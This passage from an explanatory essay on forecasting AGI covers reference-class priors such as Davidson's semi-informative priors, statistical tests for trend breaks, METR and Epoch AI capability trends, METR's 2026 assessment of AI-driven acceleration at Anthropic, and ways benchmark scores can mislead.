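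Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish expert on large projects, developed a procedure for applying the outside view to budgets. He and his colleagues collected data on 258 transport projects and found that about nine in ten cost more than planned. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads. In guidance for the British government in 2004, he calculated how much planners should add to their estimates. For a railway, adding 40% would give an even chance of staying within the budget, and adding 57% an 80% chance.

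Planners used the method on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh with an estimated cost of £255 million. Adding 40% gave £357 million, and adding 57% gave £400 million. Because trams run on streets, someone could have argued that they belong with roads, for which an 80% chance of staying within budget required adding only 32%, giving £337 million. The choice of class changed the estimate by more than £60 million, but the original figure was too low under either class.

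Flyvbjerg had many finished projects, measured in the same way, and a new case that plainly resembled them. A forecaster of AGI has none of these advantages. In a 2021 essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people were using "outside view" for methods with much weaker support, including trend extrapolation, averaging several forecasts, deferring to experts and even distrusting a conclusion because it sounded strange. He recommended dropping the term and naming the method. This helps because someone who extends METR's trend line and someone who expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity can both claim to take the outside view, and Flyvbjerg's success with railways doesn't show that either is right.

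### Davidson's priors for AGI

Davidson (2021) tried to forecast AGI from the outside view in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns only how much labour and computing power went into AI research, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what probability this person should assign to AGI by the end of 2036. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

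The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for forecasting from a record of successes and failures alone. Under this rule, the chance of success after n failures in a row is 1/(n + 2) on the next attempt. If each year of research counts as an attempt, 65 failures from 1956 to 2020 imply a 1/67 chance of success in 2021 and about a 20% chance of success by the end of 2036.

Davidson rejects this because of what the rule would have implied in 1956. With no failures yet, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten years. Anyone in 1956 could have known that ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. He therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance for the first year. If it is 1/N, then after n failures

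chance of success next year = 1 / (N + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2. For several years in a row, we multiply the chances of failing in each one. The chance of failing next year is (N + n − 1)/(N + n), the chance of then failing the year after is (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves

chance of success within m years = m / (N + n + m − 1)

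With n = 65 and m = 16, the results are:

| Chance in the first year | Calculation | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 16 / 180 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 16 / 380 | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 16 / 1,080 | 1.5% |

The 65 years of failure to build AGI since 1956 matter less than people tend to think. If the yearly chance of success started at 1/300, those failures lower it only to 1/365. Ignoring them entirely would raise the chance of success within 16 years only from 4.2% to 5.1%. Someone who cites the failures to argue that AGI by 2036 is very unlikely is really relying on a belief that AGI was always going to take centuries.

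Davidson's full rule also has a setting for how quickly failure should lower the forecast, which reflects how sure the forecaster was of the first-year chance. He tests settings by asking whether the changes they produce seem reasonable. He thinks 50 years of failure should not cut a 1/100 chance as far as 1/600, but should cut it further than 1/105. The formulas above use his preferred setting, which cuts it to 1/150. The most sceptical setting he favours would lower the 8.9% to 6.4% and hardly change the 1.5%.

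### Where the first-year chance comes from

The formula's result therefore depends mostly on the first-year chance, which Davidson estimates from four reference classes. The last column below shows that result for each of his figures.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | How informative Davidson finds it | Implied chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most | Above 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% |
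| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat | Below 7.6% |
| Major technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly | Below 8.9% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least | 6.4% |

He gives the most weight to the class of ambitious technologies because building AGI has been a central aim of AI research from the start, and most relevant experts think it is possible. He lists 11 scientific and technological successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, as he notes, so his cautious estimate assumes only a 25% chance of success within a century.

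The class of transforming developments responds to the objection that AGI would change too much to be realistic. If such changes are rare, AGI must be at least as rare. But Davidson counts only two in history, and perhaps neither had an impact comparable to AGI's. The class of technologies under development in 2020 serves to check the method. If the same reasoning, applied to ten major technologies, predicted that several would arrive within a decade, the first-year chance would be too high.

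The conjectures have the best data of the four classes but, in his view, the least in common with AGI, which is Reichenbach's difficulty again. The yearly rate of 1/170 also comes from a time when only humans were trying to prove the conjectures.

Davidson settles on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, and his best guess is 1/300. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from him by at least a factor of three in either direction.

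His final forecast is higher than 4.2% because he doesn't only count calendar years as attempts. He also counts each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computing power used to develop the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain many more attempts. His central estimates are 8% when he counts research work and 15% when he counts computing power. He gives each of the three definitions an initial weight of 30%, leaves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and adjusts the weights for the failure to build AGI so far. The result is about 8%, and other choices that he finds plausible give results from 1% to 18%.

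A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the framework, objected that a "first trial" for AGI makes no sense and that the approach is useless. Research does build on earlier research, and nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson replies that the trials are a convenience, and that what matters is how the forecaster spreads probability over the total effort AGI might need. He also tried a version in which several steps must happen in sequence. It gave much lower chances of AGI in the early years, but after a few decades it agreed with the simple rule to within a factor of two.

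Others might worry that the method gives a fairly high probability to anything people have tried for long enough, such as turning lead into gold. Davidson answers that alchemy needs different inputs, because alchemists started much earlier, few people are trying now, and a forecaster should put more initial weight on the goal being impossible. This is a fair defence of the formula, but the formula doesn't solve the reference class problem, because forecasters still have to judge which cases AGI resembles when they choose N.

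The framework also improves on Lindy's law, which uses only how long something has already lasted. Davidson gives the example of a month-old building, which no one expects to come down next month because most buildings last for decades. Lindy's law gave a seven-year AI trend a 22% chance of changing within two years. A forecaster who, before the trend began, would have expected it to last ten years should put the chance at 2/19, or about 11%.

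### When the prior stops mattering

Davidson names several situations where a prior like his isn't useful. If Apple has announced the release date of the next iPhone, forecasters don't need to know how often new phones come out. If progress towards a goal is measurable and steady, as it was for the number of transistors on a chip, they can extrapolate it. And if an event has obvious precursors that haven't happened yet, as with a large city on Mars, they can rule it out for a while.

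AI fits these descriptions only in part. METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's index measure progress, but nobody knows what score on either would amount to AGI, so a forecaster can use them to estimate how fast AI is improving but not how far it is from AGI.

A forecast that ignores the speed of progress can fall even while AI improves quickly. If 2026 ends without AGI, six more failures will have been added to Davidson's 65, and with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6%. In those six years, the time horizon of the leading models went from seconds to about a day, but the formula would give the same result if AI had made no progress. Davidson says that he left out all evidence about how capable AI systems are, and that people with good evidence of that kind should rely less on his number.

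How much less depends on the strength of the evidence. The next table uses Bayes' rule to update his three forecasts on evidence that is 10, 100 or 1,000 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

| Starting forecast | 10 times as likely | 100 times as likely | 1,000 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 13% | 60% | 94% |
| 4.2% | 31% | 81% | 98% |
| 8.9% | 49% | 91% | 99% |

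Evidence with a Bayes factor of ten leaves a wide gap between the forecasters, so the choice of reference class still matters. At 100, they all think AGI by 2036 is more likely than not, and at 1,000 their original disagreement hardly matters. Single benchmark results are much weaker evidence. The twelve-hour reading for Claude Opus 4.6 was only about 1.25 times as likely under fast growth as under slow growth. Even if such results were equally strong evidence about AGI, it would take 21 independent ones to reach a factor of 100.

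A forecaster who adds such evidence also has to avoid counting it twice. Davidson suggests raising his estimate in light of Cotra's biological anchors, which gave slightly higher probabilities for the coming decades. But her forecast depends on the growth of computing power, and so does the version of his that counts attempts by computation. Someone who starts from that version and then adjusts fully for Cotra's report counts the same growth twice.

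### When new evidence changes the class

New evidence can also show that the forecaster was using the wrong reference class. If a scan finds that Alice has a serious heart condition, her insurer should use the death rate for people with that condition, rather than slightly adjust the rate for women her age.

Davidson lets forecasters start counting failures later. A forecaster might decide that the years before 2000 are weak evidence because computing power comparable to a human brain's was not affordable until about then. With a first-year chance of 1/100, starting in 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 12%. With 1/300, it rises only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Discarding old failures therefore makes little difference to someone who started out thinking AGI was very hard. Recent progress can make a large difference to that person only by changing the first-year chance, which means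 changing the class of technologies that AGI belongs with.

In 2021 AGI was one of many ambitious goals that a scientific field was pursuing. A forecaster could now put it in a narrower class of goals for which partial versions already work and are improving quickly. Under Reichenbach's rule, she should use the narrower class if she can find reliable statistics for it.

She also has to avoid the mistake of grouping Flint with the short-lived dachshunds. If she includes only technologies that improved rapidly just before they succeeded, she has selected for success, and AGI will look close whether or not it is. She should write down the definition first and then include every past technology that met it at the time, whether or not the technology succeeded. Nuclear fusion would qualify, because experimental reactors improved rapidly between the 1970s and the 1990s, though no commercial power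 plant followed. Davidson proposed a similar test, listing what people in 1920 expected to be the major developments of the twentieth century and checking how well his method would have forecast them.

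## How to tell a trend break from an outlier

A forecaster who puts AGI among the rapidly improving technologies assumes that the improvement will last. A trend break is a lasting change in a trend's rate, while an outlier is one unusual data point, after which the old trend resumes. A surprising result can also be a step, a one-time jump in level that leaves the growth rate unchanged.

### One line or two

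Statisticians usually test for a break by fitting the data twice, once with a single straight line and once with two lines that join at a corner. One formula covers both:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here t is the date, y is the quantity, such as a time horizon counted in doublings, and b is the old rate. The last term is zero until date τ and then adds c to the slope, so there is no break if c is zero.

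Two lines never fit worse than one, because c can always be set to zero, so a better fit alone proves nothing. Analysts therefore penalise the extra parameters, often with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln(n)

n is the number of data points, k is the number of parameters, and RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the points and the line. The version with the lower BIC is preferred. Because the corner adds two parameters, c and τ, it has to remove at least 35% of the squared error to lower the BIC with 11 data points, and at least 17% with 40.

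A few points at the end of a series rarely settle the matter, because the two lines have hardly separated. Suppose a time horizon that had doubled every seven months starts doubling every three and a half. A new leading model arrives every two months, and each measurement has an error with a standard deviation of half a doubling. Even if we know the old trend and the date of the change exactly, the evidence builds up slowly:

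| Months since the change | New models | Gap between the two lines (doublings) | Estimated change in slope ÷ its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.57 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.86 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 4 | 1.14 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 6 | 1.71 | 5.5 |

The last column gives the typical result, and individual cases will vary. By convention, a ratio of about 2 counts as significant, so a doubling of the growth rate typically takes six months to detect. With errors as large as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6, it would take about ten months.

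### Choosing the date after seeing the data

That threshold of 2 assumes that the analyst chose τ in advance. Usually she sets τ where the graph seems to bend, or has a computer try every date and keep the one that fits best. If she tested ten unrelated dates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, she would have about a 40% chance of finding a break in a trend that never changed. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is below 40% but well above 5%.

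The economist Donald Andrews worked out the correction in 1993. In the standard case, where the analyst looks for a change in one coefficient anywhere in the middle 70% of the data, the ratio has to reach about 3. In the table, that delays the verdict from six months to eight. Forecasters need the same correction even if they never run a search, because they usually ask about a break after seeing a surprising new model, and then they place the break just before it.

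### Epoch AI's study

In April 2026 Epoch AI published a study of whether AI capabilities had accelerated. The researchers used four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index they built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index built from WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. They fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. One was a pair of lines joined at a corner, and they used the BIC to decide whether to include the corner.

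They then tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. For the ECI, they fitted every curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors over the following six months, then added one more model and repeated the test. A curve with unnecessary parameters fits noise and does badly on this test. They also ran it on four versions of the data, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress, and checked whether leaving out observations changed which curve did best.

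On three of the four measures, the researchers found strong evidence that progress had sped up compared with a single line fitted from 2023 onwards. Separate lines for reasoning models and all other models did best across those three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But on any one measure, several other accelerating curves did about as well, and they give very different forecasts for 2028. The study is therefore good evidence that the single line had failed, but it is much weaker evidence about which curve should replace it.

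It gives no single break date because its two lines are for two kinds of model. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, but Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI dates the faster trend on the ECI to early 2024. If that date is right, reasoning models can't have started the trend.

A jump could explain the mismatch. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an index rises 8 points a year, jumps 4 points in September 2024 and then rises 16 points a year. If we extend the later line backwards, it meets the earlier one in March 2024, six months before the jump. A model made of two joined lines can't include the jump, so its fitted corner would move towards March, and an analyst who uses it will tend to date such a break too early.

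A single line fitted the WeirdML index best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on that setting. If so, the exception supports the idea that reinforcement learning caused the break elsewhere. But the index includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could also contain a break that went unnoticed.

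### The slowdown that wasn't

As the faster trend was beginning, many people thought progress was slowing. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, called Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, had plateaued. A slowdown seemed plausible because companies had already used most of the good text on the internet.

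METR's later figures show no slowdown. On its current tasks, the time horizon was one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, two hours for OpenAI's o3 in April, and more than three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August. Over that period, the time horizon doubled about every three months.

The reports about pre-training may well have been accurate, but it was a mistake to treat a slowdown in one input as a slowdown in overall progress when companies were already turning to reinforcement learning. A forecaster weighing one disappointing model against the long-run trend would have done better to stick with the trend.

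### METR's estimates and the choice of tasks

METR's own figures changed as the evidence for faster growth accumulated. Its March 2025 estimate of a seven-month doubling time came with a note that growth in 2024 might have been faster, with a doubling every three to five months, but only six models supported that. During 2025, as METR later recalled, the growth it measured was still consistent with the historical trend. In January 2026 it published new estimates on its expanded task set:

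| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures since 2019 barely differ between the old and new tasks because METR reused the oldest models' scores instead of retesting them. Growth since 2024 was 1.8 times the rate since 2019 on the old tasks and 2.2 times on the new ones. Both ratios understate the break because the rate since 2019 also covers the fast years from 2024 on.

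The speed-up appears on both sets of tasks, but its size depends on which set is used. Lower scores for the older models account for part of the change, because lowering the start of a line makes it steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and therefore measure a slightly different trend. The new doubling time since 2023 falls within the old estimate's confidence interval (129 to 211 days), but METR warns against finding this very reassuring, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks and most of the tasks stayed the same.

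METR also changed its testing software, which showed how much scores can vary on the same tasks. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 with the new software, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR attributes only a small part of the revised trend to the software. Still, swings of this size in individual models help explain why METR needed nearly two years of data to be sure of the faster rate, which by November it estimated as a doubling every 3.6 months.

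### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic tracks its models' progress with its own version of the ECI, usually called the AECI, which includes internal as well as public benchmarks. Scores on this index had risen in a straight line until Mythos Preview, which scored about 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. A gain of that size would normally have taken about six months.

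*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay published that spring, reports how much faster Anthropic's progress looked depending on where the company placed the break:

| Break placed at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

Moving the break by one model more than doubles the speed-up, because Mythos Preview is then the only model after it, and its score, including any error, sets the slope. The essay also calculated that if the fast rate continued, with time horizons doubling every month from about 87 hours for Mythos Preview, the best model would reach over 11,000 hours by the end of the year, or more than five years of full-time work. The essay called this unlikely, and by November METR was reporting time horizons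 of up to 27 hours for public models, although on harder tasks.

Extra computing power could plausibly explain the Mythos Preview jump without a faster rate of progress. Todd points out that the model cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. An unusually large training run brings future progress forward, but a company can't repeat the increase every few months. Epoch AI estimates that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, if Mythos Preview had five times the training computation of a normal model, the extra computation alone would be worth about eight months of progress. The jump put Anthropic only four to seven months ahead of its previous trend, so extra computation could account for all of it.

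Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, guessed that Mythos Preview took around 10^27 operations to train, roughly what the long-run trend for the whole industry would predict. Its computing power may therefore have been high only for an Anthropic model. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to research by its staff. The people involved told the company in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic did not publish the details.

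Todd was also sceptical that AI had sped up Anthropic's research enough to produce the jump. In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Greenblatt thought the true figure was about 1.6. Since research also needs computing power for experiments, Todd calculated that a 1.6-fold gain in productivity would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. The poll also asked about Mythos Preview itself, whereas the models available during its development were earlier and weaker. Todd thought the most likely explanation was a fluke or an unusually large training run, and added that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and may have been catching up.

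These explanations predict different results for later models. If Mythos Preview was an outlier, later models should fall back to the old trend line. If it was a step, the largest models should stay a constant distance above that line, and if it was a break, the distance should keep growing. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and landed on the old line. This is weak evidence against a break, because Opus 4.7 was smaller and Anthropic had probably developed the two models side by side. Todd proposed waiting to see whether the next one or two big releases were also above the trend.

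By November there was enough data to rule out the simplest explanations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the data from public models alone could still be described as a jump at Mythos with no change in growth rate. Scores for Anthropic's unreleased models didn't fit that description. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fitted quite well. So extra computation and a faster rate may both have contributed.

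In April, Anthropic used the earlier break date to calculate a speed-up of 1.86 times, almost the same as the estimate METR reached seven months later with several more models. The 4.28 figure was far too high. This is only one case, but when several break dates are reasonable, the one with more data points after it usually deserves more trust.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data, and METR published the result on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and drew on some fifteen interviews and data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It did not ask to try the unreleased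 models itself.

METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, applies to well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the earlier period. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the METR team accepted this conclusion.

The published evidence is mainly the AECI. METR placed the break in October 2025, and its main estimate was that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date as before it (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before.

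The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the effect of the analysts' own choices, which matter more. An index like this needs an assumption about how the difficulty of test questions varies. METR tried alternative assumptions and found that most fitted the data about equally well, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. An estimate of 1.1 would mean there is hardly a break, so there is some reason to doubt it, though the whole range lies above 1.

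Anthropic's unreleased models make it easier to test for a break because they add data points after the suspected break. METR could also date each model by when most Anthropic staff got access to it, which removes the delay before a public release. These models don't solve the problem of having data from only a few companies. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later growth look too fast, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

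*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, offers another explanation. On the public ECI, the rate of improvement of OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, and that of Anthropic's models doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the leading edge followed whichever was ahead, so the industry's overall rate did not quadruple. It looks as if Anthropic was simply slower to apply reinforcement learning on a large scale. Nobody attributed OpenAI's 2024 speed-up to AI coding agents, because the agents weren't good enough then.

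METR explains the cause differently. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation. It thought factors other than AI played a large part in the speed-up of late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it, a judgement it called substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, progress would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help and twice the old rate with it. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause either. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another described trying far more ideas now that each no longer took a day or two to implement. In informal polls, staff estimated their own speed-up from the best internal model at about twelvefold, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

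Readers can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts on the grounds that they could help other developers speed up. The AECI can show that progress got faster but not why, so the public evidence doesn't distinguish METR's explanation from nostalgebraist's.

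METR's word still carries considerable weight, because METR had access that no critic had and criticised Anthropic where it could. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. That report had put AI's speed-up of research at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private version that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

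METR also disclosed reasons for caution about itself. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Before METR reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

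METR listed reasons its estimate could be too high. The speed-up may apply only to tasks that a computer or language model can grade, not to messier work. The earlier period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already solve most of the questions. On the other hand, the estimate could be too low, for instance if AI is closer to automating research than METR could tell. METR believed that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it soon might. The report moved many forecasters towards earlier dates, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called it the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years.

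### Google DeepMind's figures

A few weeks earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company treated this as a step, crediting it to more computing power and organisational investment.

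Both findings can be true. Companies adopt new methods at different times, and if Anthropic had doubled its pace while Google DeepMind had not, the speed-up across all developers would fall somewhere in between, as METR's 1.4 does. Google DeepMind's evidence also suggests that having AI write most of the code isn't enough to double the pace of progress, since AI does so at both companies.

However, Google DeepMind measured itself, and no outsider had the kind of access METR had at Anthropic. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, also gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The pace may have changed since the October figures, or he may have been describing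 gains too recent to change the index's trend. An interview doesn't measure the rate of progress, so the October figures remain the better evidence for the period they cover.

### When people miss changes and when they imagine them

In *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005), Cade Massey and George Wu studied how well people detect such changes. Participants watched someone draw red and blue balls, one at a time, from a mostly red bin. Before each draw, there was a fixed chance that the draws would switch permanently to a mostly blue bin. Participants knew this chance and the contents of both bins. After each ball, they estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

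Massey and Wu varied the system's stability, setting the chance of a switch between 2% and 20% per draw, and how informative each ball was. A blue ball was only 1.5 times as likely after the switch as before it when the bins were 60% and 40% red, but nine times as likely when they were 90% and 10% red.

The correct answers differ enormously. Let o be the odds that the switch has happened, q the chance of a switch before each draw, and d how many times likelier a blue ball is after the switch. After a blue ball,

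new odds = d × (o + q) / (1 − q)

If there is a 20% chance of a switch before each draw, and a blue ball is 9 times as likely after a switch as before it, a single blue ball raises the probability that a switch has happened from zero to 69%. If the chance of a switch is 2% and a blue ball is only 1.5 times as likely after one, three blue balls in a row raise that probability only to 13%.

Participants' estimates differed much less than that. They reacted mainly to the balls they saw and too little to the system that produced them, a pattern Massey and Wu called system neglect. They missed real changes most often when the system was unstable and the balls were informative, and saw false changes most often when it was stable and the balls were noisy.

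AI forecasting has mostly resembled the stable, noisy case. In the six or seven years to early 2026, METR's trend changed once, in 2024. If a leading model arrives every two months, the chance of a break is roughly 3% per release. Claude Opus 4.6's reading was only about 1.25 times as likely under faster growth as under slower growth, so it was less informative than a ball from the noisiest bins. The experiments suggest that people will overreact to single releases in these conditions, and the slowdown stories of late 2024 fit that pattern.

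If AI now speeds up AI research, trend breaks should become more common, and an analyst can learn much more from a dozen internal models than from one public release. More frequent breaks and better evidence may move forecasters towards the conditions in which Massey and Wu's participants reacted too little. A forecaster who learned from 2024 to distrust every apparent break could then miss the next real one.

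### Whether a known cause is enough

Knowing of a cause that could produce a break raises the probability of one before any results come in, just as raising the chance of a switch does in Massey and Wu's experiment. Suppose the results so far are four times as likely after a break as without one. A forecaster who started at 10% should now be at 31%, and one who started at 40% because she knew of a good cause should be at 73%. The second forecaster can reasonably accept a break several months before the statistical test would detect one.

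But causes are easy to find once the result is known. Something new happens in AI every month, and an analyst who picks the explanation after seeing the graph has the same problem as one who picks the date of the break that way. A cause deserves extra weight if someone proposed it beforehand and worked out how large its effect should be. Todd did this in the spring for AI's help with research and found the effect too small to explain Mythos Preview. That result lowered the probability of a break, and a larger effect could have raised it.

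A real cause should also leave some things unchanged. If reinforcement learning caused the 2024 break, scores should have sped up most on tasks where companies can check answers automatically, and Epoch AI's results broadly fit that. Two explanations for Anthropic's speed-up lead to the same forecast for 2026 but different ones for 2027. If the cause is AI's help with research, other companies should speed up as they come to rely on equally capable AI systems. If the cause is a late start on reinforcement learning, Anthropic's rate should stay near its new level or fall back as that method runs out of room.

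The false alarm of 2024 shows the limits of this reasoning. The cause was real and people knew about it in advance, but it affected one input while another was growing quickly. A forecaster who accepts that AI's help speeds up progress now needs to check whether changes in other inputs offset it, because growth in chip sales has slowed and companies can't keep raising the share of computing power they give to reinforcement learning.

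While the cause is in doubt, one average growth rate makes a poor forecast. In April, Anthropic calculated rates of 15.5 points a year before the break and 28.8 after it. A forecaster who thinks the faster rate has a 70% chance of lasting would get a weighted average of about 25 points a year, or 50 over two years. But over two years the index will rise 31 points if the old rate returns at once, and 58 if the faster rate lasts. She should publish both figures with their probabilities, because she doesn't expect a rise of 50 in either case.

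## Whether benchmark results measure useful work

The index measures test results, whether it rises 31 points or 58. Someone deciding how many engineers to hire wants to know how much of their work AI will do, and even a very accurate test score may be a poor guide to that. Statisticians call this a question of construct validity, meaning whether a number measures what people want it to.

Forecasters can include the problem in their precision weights. When they use a score as evidence about work, its error has two parts:

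error variance = s_m² + s_g²

s_m is the measurement error of the score, and s_g is the uncertainty about how the score translates into work. Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the longest real job that an AI can finish alone, and her prior has a standard deviation of one doubling. A benchmark accurate to half a doubling would get a weight of 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.80 if its tasks were just like the real jobs. If she can only guess the ratio between the two to within two doublings, or a factor of four either way, the weight falls to 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 4) = 0.19. Halving the benchmark's own error would raise it only to 0.20. She would learn more from deployment evidence, meaning data on what AI systems accomplish in actual work, because it can show her how scores translate.

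### Which way each flaw pushes a forecast

A saturated test makes progress look slower than it is. A model that already solves 96% of a benchmark can gain at most four more points, however much better it gets. Faulty questions reduce the possible gain further. OpenAI found that some tests in coding benchmarks are too strict because their writers had one particular fix in mind, so a model that solves the problem another way can fail.

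Saturation mostly makes METR's time horizon estimates more uncertain. METR lowered the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times its central estimate by adding tasks in January. Opus 4.6 came out a week later, with an upper bound 5.5 times its central estimate.

Choosing tasks because a computer can check them makes forecasts of AI performance on work in general too high, in both level and growth. Every task in METR's main set has an automatic scorer, and Epoch AI found the recent speed-up mainly in work that computers can check. This choice doesn't bias forecasts of the benchmark itself.

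Tuning to tests also inflates scores. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) points out that the leading models of 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could tune a model to them, perhaps without meaning to. Training material that resembled three of the tasks could raise the pass rate in that range by up to 21 percentage points. If companies tune newer models more heavily than older ones, the growth in time horizons looks faster than it is.

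Errors in estimates of how long tasks take humans can make forecast growth too fast or too slow. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, METR relies on an expert's estimate for 29% of its tasks, and for most of the longest ones, because it has no usable human time for them. If the estimates for long tasks were 1.5 times too long, the newest models' horizons would be up to 0.58 doublings too high, while older models' horizons would hardly change. Growth that appeared to be 3.3 doublings in a year, or one every 3.6 months, could then be as low as about 2.75, or one every 4.4 months.

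| Flaw | Estimate of AI's present ability at work | Estimate of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated tests | Too low on ordinary benchmarks, very uncertain for time horizons | Too low |
| Tasks chosen because they can be checked | Too high | Too high while training favours such tasks |
| Tuning to tests | Too high | Too high if tuning is increasing |
| Human times estimated too long | Too high for the newest models | Too high |
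| Human times estimated too short | Too low for the newest models | Too low |

Nobody has measured the size of these effects well enough to subtract them. A forecaster who cuts every score by a fixed amount will do worst on saturated tests, where the true figure is probably higher.

### METR's harder tasks

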